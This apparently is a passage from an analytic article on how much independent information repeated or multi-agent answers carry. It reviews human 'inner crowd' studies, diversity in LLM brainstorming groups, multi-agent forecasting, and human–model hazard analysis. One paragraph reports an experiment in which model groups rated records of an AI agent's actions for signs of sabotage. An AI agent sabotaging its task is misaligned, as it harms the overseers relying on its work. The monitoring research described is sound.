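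Across questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. It corrects for a misleading belief that most people share, provided that some people know the right answer and know that the others don't. If everyone has the same misconception, their predictions contain no information that could correct it. The rule suits questions with a fixed set of answers, including yes-or-no forecasts. A team could also use it to decide whether a disputed entry belongs on a merged hazard list, but it can't recover a failure mode that nobody listed.

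### Asking one person twice

The closest human counterpart to sampling one model repeatedly is asking the same person again. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They asked for a second guess without warning, immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Adding an immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as adding another person's guess, and adding one made three weeks later helped about a third as much.

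Kish's formula gives a rough estimate of how much further guesses from the same person would add. If two immediate guesses count as 1.1 people, they correlate at about 0.82, and any number of such guesses would count as at most about 1.2 people. If two guesses three weeks apart count as 1.33 people, the correlation is 0.5 and the maximum is two people. The calculation treats different people as independent, although they also share errors.

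Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, found a similar limit in a much larger dataset of 1.2 million guesses from competitions with prizes. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, and more so when time had passed between them. But the average of many guesses from the same person was barely better than the average of two guesses from different people.

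In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tried to get the benefit of a delay between estimates without making people wait. They asked students for the dates of historical events. Before making a second estimate, some students had to assume that their first was wrong, think of reasons why, and decide whether it had been too high or too low. Averaging the two estimates reduced these students' error by about 4%, but barely reduced the error of students who simply estimated again.

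White and Antonakis (2013) challenged this result. Many students who simply estimated again had repeated their first answer, which guarantees no gain. White and Antonakis found that both groups improved equally on measures of accuracy that did not depend on how often students repeated an answer. Herzog and Hertwig defended their method in a reply. Preventing people from repeating an answer may itself be useful, but the disagreement leaves it unclear whether the instructions also lead to better second estimates.

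Having a person wait or reconsider before answering again is meant to prevent dependence between their answers, and the experiments support this only for estimates. A model has no counterpart to the three-week delay, because a new session starts from the same weights whenever it runs. A model's repeated answers also seem to be worth less than a person's, since in Fortuna and Bertalanič's results they are worth at most about 1.1 independent answers, however many are collected.

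## Experiments on what instances are told and whether they talk

A team can try to make instances less alike by using different models, giving them different information or roles, or letting them read one another's answers. Persona prompts in isolated sessions change only the role, and they broadened the pool of fitness products. The stakeholder network for the companion chatbot both changed the roles and let instances communicate, so its results can't fully separate the effects of the two.

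### Roles and rank in a discussion

In a study of diversity collapse, Chen and colleagues tested roles and discussion patterns with more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 machine-learning topics. In the main experiments, three instances of DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic for several rounds and then wrote one proposal together. The researchers ran each arrangement 50 times per topic. A language model then scored 60 proposals from each arrangement on a scale of 1 to 10.

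| Group | Diversity (Vendi score) | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal: first-year PhD students of equal rank | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Leader-led: a senior expert directs two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Vertical: senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| Naive: no distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
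| Interdisciplinary: experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The diversity scores pool the proposals from all 20 topics, yet none reaches 20, so they are useful only for comparing groups, not as literal counts of ideas. The expert groups' proposals scored 0.6 points higher overall and were individually more novel than the student groups', but they resembled one another. The student groups produced the most varied pool, and their proposals were the easiest to carry out. DeepSeek-V3 was also the judge, so the quality scores may reflect that model's biases.

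Counting the different words in the titles also supports the difference in diversity, and doesn't rely on embeddings. The student groups used 958 different words in 632 titles, while the expert groups used 729 in 924 titles. Many of the experts' titles combined the same few terms, such as "multi-scale", "computational" and "clinical".

Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to expertise combined with hierarchy, not to expertise alone. When they removed the leader and gave all three instances equal rank, "senior" researchers produced slightly more varied proposals on each topic than "junior" ones. Changing the instructions from directive to open-ended made no significant difference. In groups with a leader, the leader assigned each collaborator a direction at the start. Collaborators opened a turn with deferential phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of sessions, and with disagreement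 in fewer than 1%.

This explanation doesn't fit all the results. The interdisciplinary groups had no leader but were the least diverse, while the leader-led groups came second. The leader-led groups do look narrower when diversity is measured within each topic, the better measure for a team reviewing one product. They score 2.29, close to the interdisciplinary groups' 2.20 and below the student groups' 2.76. This measure also reduces the students' lead over the interdisciplinary experts from 74% to 25%. The students wrote about 1,200 words per session, compared with about 340 from the leader's two collaborators, so longer discussions may explain some of their advantage.

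### Group size and the pattern of exchange

As the groups grew from three agents to seven, diversity per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, mostly because the researchers divided the diversity score by the number of agents. The score itself rose from 3.09 to 3.32. Each discussion produced one proposal however many agents took part, so the researchers always compared 50 proposals per topic. If the four extra agents had not changed the score, diversity per agent would still have fallen to 0.44.

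More than doubling the number of agents in a conversation made the final proposals about 7% more varied. This is weak evidence of what seven separate lists would add, because the score doesn't count ideas that an agent raised but the group dropped.

Chen and colleagues also compared several patterns of exchange. In the standard pattern, agents take turns in one discussion. In another, software divides the agents into new random subgroups each round, and each agent sees only its subgroup's messages. A third follows the nominal group technique, in which agents write separately before they talk. In a fourth, called recursive, every agent sees the whole history in every round.

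The researchers conclude that separate writing and subgroups preserve diversity. Groups that wrote first began with the most varied contributions, and subgroups kept up the most criticism later in the discussion. The final proposals fit this conclusion less well. The table gives the average diversity within a topic before and after each change.

| What changed | Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
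| Role | Interdisciplinary experts to equal students | 2.20 | 2.76 |
| Model | Interdisciplinary experts, one model to three | 2.20 | 2.94 |
| Model | Equal students, one model to three | 2.76 | 3.40 |
| Exchange | GPT-5.1 experts, standard to writing first | 1.66 | 2.53 |
| Exchange | GPT-5.1 experts, standard to recursive | 1.66 | 2.82 |
| Exchange | DeepSeek-V3 senior researchers, recursive to writing first | 3.13 | 2.67 |
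| Group size | Three agents to seven | 3.09 | 3.32 |

With GPT-5.1, writing first was much better than the standard discussion, but with both models it was worse than the recursive pattern. This may be because agents that write alone begin every conversation with the model's most obvious ideas, as GPT-4o did when it wrote one idea per session. In that case, writing separately can increase variety within a conversation without making the final proposals differ between conversations. A team that kept every separately written item would not lose that variety.

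Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. The paper gives diversity scores of both 2.20 and 3.09 for what it describes as the same DeepSeek-V3 expert groups, and doesn't explain the difference.

The mixed groups combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In a smaller test on five topics, mixing models did not help the student groups, but in the test on all 20 topics, it raised diversity on 19. The smaller test probably understated the benefit of mixing, because it compared 25 mixed-model proposals per topic with 50 from a single model, and Vendi scores tend to rise with the number of texts.

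### Different reading for each instance

Instances can also work from different information while the model and instructions stay the same. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* tests this by comparing five ways of choosing the papers a model reads before proposing a research idea. The main comparison used 15 topics and four models from 2025. For each topic and selection method, a model received ten sets of eight papers and wrote five ideas from each set.

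As with the 2026 models, sharing one set of papers made the ideas less diverse, here by 5.6–17.9% compared with using no papers. When the researchers pooled ideas from different sets, the ideas were 10.2–18.1% more diverse than with no papers under four of the five selection methods. The fifth method followed chains of citations through time and chose sets that closely resembled one another, and its pooled ideas were 0.8% less diverse than with no papers. Different documents therefore increase diversity only if their contents differ enough.

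The researchers also traced which papers influenced each idea by removing one paper at a time and measuring how much the model's probabilities changed for the words of the finished idea. Each idea had a motivation, a core idea, an approach and a plan for testing it. In 79.3% of ideas, only one or two of the eight papers ranked as the strongest influence on any of these parts.

The order of the papers mattered too. Even after the researchers shuffled the papers, the one shown first received 21.7–34.5% of the measured influence, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. If the chatbot team's sessions all read the same incident reports in the same order, many of the lists may draw mainly on the same one or two reports.

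Compared with using no papers, reading papers raised the average diversity score across the five methods by 0.015 in the 2025 models but lowered it by 0.015 in their 2026 successors. The change was mainly because the newer models gave more varied answers without papers. Pooling across different sets of papers still produced more variety than using one set.

Diversity scores also don't measure whether a document, such as a user's complaint, reveals a failure mode that the model would otherwise almost never list.

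### A model version of Delphi with separate evidence

Forecasting experiments can show whether different information also makes answers more accurate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluations of groups of agents report how different the models are and how much their evidence overlaps.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, adapted the Delphi method to language models. Each yes-or-no question comes with up to 20 documents. Software gives the most relevant half to all three instances of GPT-5.4-mini and divides the rest among them, so each instance has a few documents that the others lack. Each instance writes a probability and an argument that cites its documents. It then reads the others' arguments and cited documents, but not their probabilities, and forecasts again. The group's forecast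 is the average of the second forecasts.

Li and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model of error. Suppose a weight s of each agent's error comes from the shared documents and the rest from its private ones. If V and W are the variances of these two kinds of error, then:

error correlation = s²V / (s²V + (1 − s)²W)

With s = 0.5 and equal variances, the correlation is 0.5, and by Kish's formula three agents count as 1.5 independent ones. If every agent has the same documents, s is 1 and three agents count as one. This calculation assumes that errors from different private documents are unrelated. Instances with the same weights may misread different documents in similar ways, so the real correlation is probably higher.

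The researchers tested the method on 250 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and 231 from the FutureX benchmark. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Method | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents, arguments and probabilities exchanged | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Same documents, only arguments exchanged | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Separate documents, only arguments exchanged | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
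| Constant forecast at the dataset's actual "yes" rate | 0.1782 | 0.2290 |

On Polymarket, hiding the probabilities accounts for nearly all the improvement, and separate documents add almost nothing. On FutureX, the reverse is true, so the case for separate documents rests mainly on that dataset. The paper's headline improvements of 13% and 18% include a final adjustment that pulls forecasts towards 30%. Without it, the improvement over the first row is about 9% on each dataset.

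Discussion added little once the instances had separate documents. On Polymarket, the average of their forecasts before any exchange scored 0.1698, not significantly worse than the 0.1647 after discussion, so a team can get much of the benefit of separate evidence without letting the instances talk. When the instances had identical documents and saw one another's probabilities, one round of exchange removed about three quarters of their disagreement, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated.

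### Discussion among different models and among copies

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested groups of three model instances on 202 settled questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each group had either three copies of one model or one instance each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They prepared three pieces of background for each question and either gave every instance all three or gave each instance a different one. After forecasting alone, each instance read the group's forecasts and reasoning and could revise its own forecast.

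They scored the median forecast by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.693.

| Models | Background | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Separate | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Different | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Copies | Separate | 0.517 | 0.525 |
| Copies | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 |

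Discussion improved the mixed groups' scores by about 4% and did not help the copies. Only the improvement for mixed groups with shared background was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would not pass a standard correction for testing four conditions. The background did not improve forecasts made before discussion. This experiment is a weak test of separate evidence, because instances gain little from exchanging information that doesn't help them forecast.

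Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found a similar difference between mixed groups and copies. They used three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite). The models first answered alone, then exchanged very short messages for up to ten rounds. They were instructed to try to reach consensus in these exchanges.

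One task was to estimate how many plastic discs were in a photographed jar. In mixed groups, the average of three separate estimates was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8, and the estimate agreed on after discussion by about 2.5. Showing the models one another's numbers without discussion also helped, but less. Groups of copies gained nothing from discussion. The mixed groups' error remained large, so discussion did not remove most of the models' shared mistakes.

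In a task closer to safety review, the models rated records of an AI agent's actions for signs of sabotage. Discussion made the ratings of the 25 sabotage records more accurate without causing noticeable false alarms. The highest average score for a harmless record rose only from 2.7 to 2.8 out of 10, which suggests that the models did not just become more suspicious of every record.

These experiments support discussion among different models when a team needs one rating or forecast, such as the severity of each item on a merged list, but they don't support using consensus to collect the list itself.

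### Who sees whose hazard list first

The same question arises when people work with a model, because the model's list can influence what they look for. Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the hazards that people fail to consider after reading a model's analysis. People may adopt the model's categories, spend their time checking its entries instead of looking for omissions, or doubt a hazard that it did not list. Managers may also allow less time because the model produced its list quickly.

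Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work in an example where a person working alone finds 85% of hazards and the model finds 65%.

| Order of work | Calculated share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| The model writes a list, then one person reviews it | 68% |
| Three people and the model work separately, then a lead analyst merges the lists | 88% |
| People find the hazards, and the model only formats and cross-references | 84% |
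| One person writes a list, then the model looks for gaps | 90% |

These percentages come from assumed values, not measurements of safety engineers. For example, Siddique assumes the reviewer spends only 30% of the effort looking for new hazards when the model goes first. With the other assumed losses, the reviewer finds about 9% of the hazards the model missed, instead of 85%. By Siddique's formula, the model would have to find about 84% of all hazards for this order to match one person working alone. The paper gives 74%, apparently because of a calculation error.

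For separate work merged afterwards, the formula is:

share found = 1 − cb − (1 − c)(1 − h)ᵏ(1 − m)

Here h is the share of hazards one person finds, m is the share the model finds and k is the number of people. c is the strength of the dependence between contributors, and b is the chance that a shared blind spot hides a hazard from all of them. Siddique assumes c = 0.3 and b = 0.4, so all contributors miss the same 12% of hazards (0.3 × 0.4), and the merged list can't cover more than 88% however many contributors join.

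In this example, adding the model to three people's merged list raises the share of hazards found only from 87.8% to 87.9%. Adding it to one person's list raises the share from 77.5% to 84.3%. The formula gives 77.5% for one person alone, rather than the 85% that Siddique uses as the baseline, because it also subtracts the shared blind spots.

The table can't establish which order is best, because the 88% depends on having three people instead of one and the 90% doesn't account for blind spots that the person and the model share.

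Some evidence supports the underlying concern. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. That experiment doesn't provide the values needed to apply the formulas to hazard analysis.

The chatbot team could measure the effect by randomly assigning half of its reviewers to read the model's list first and the other half to write their own lists before seeing it. Both groups would have the same amount of time. The team could then compare how many valid failure modes each group found that were missing from the model's list.
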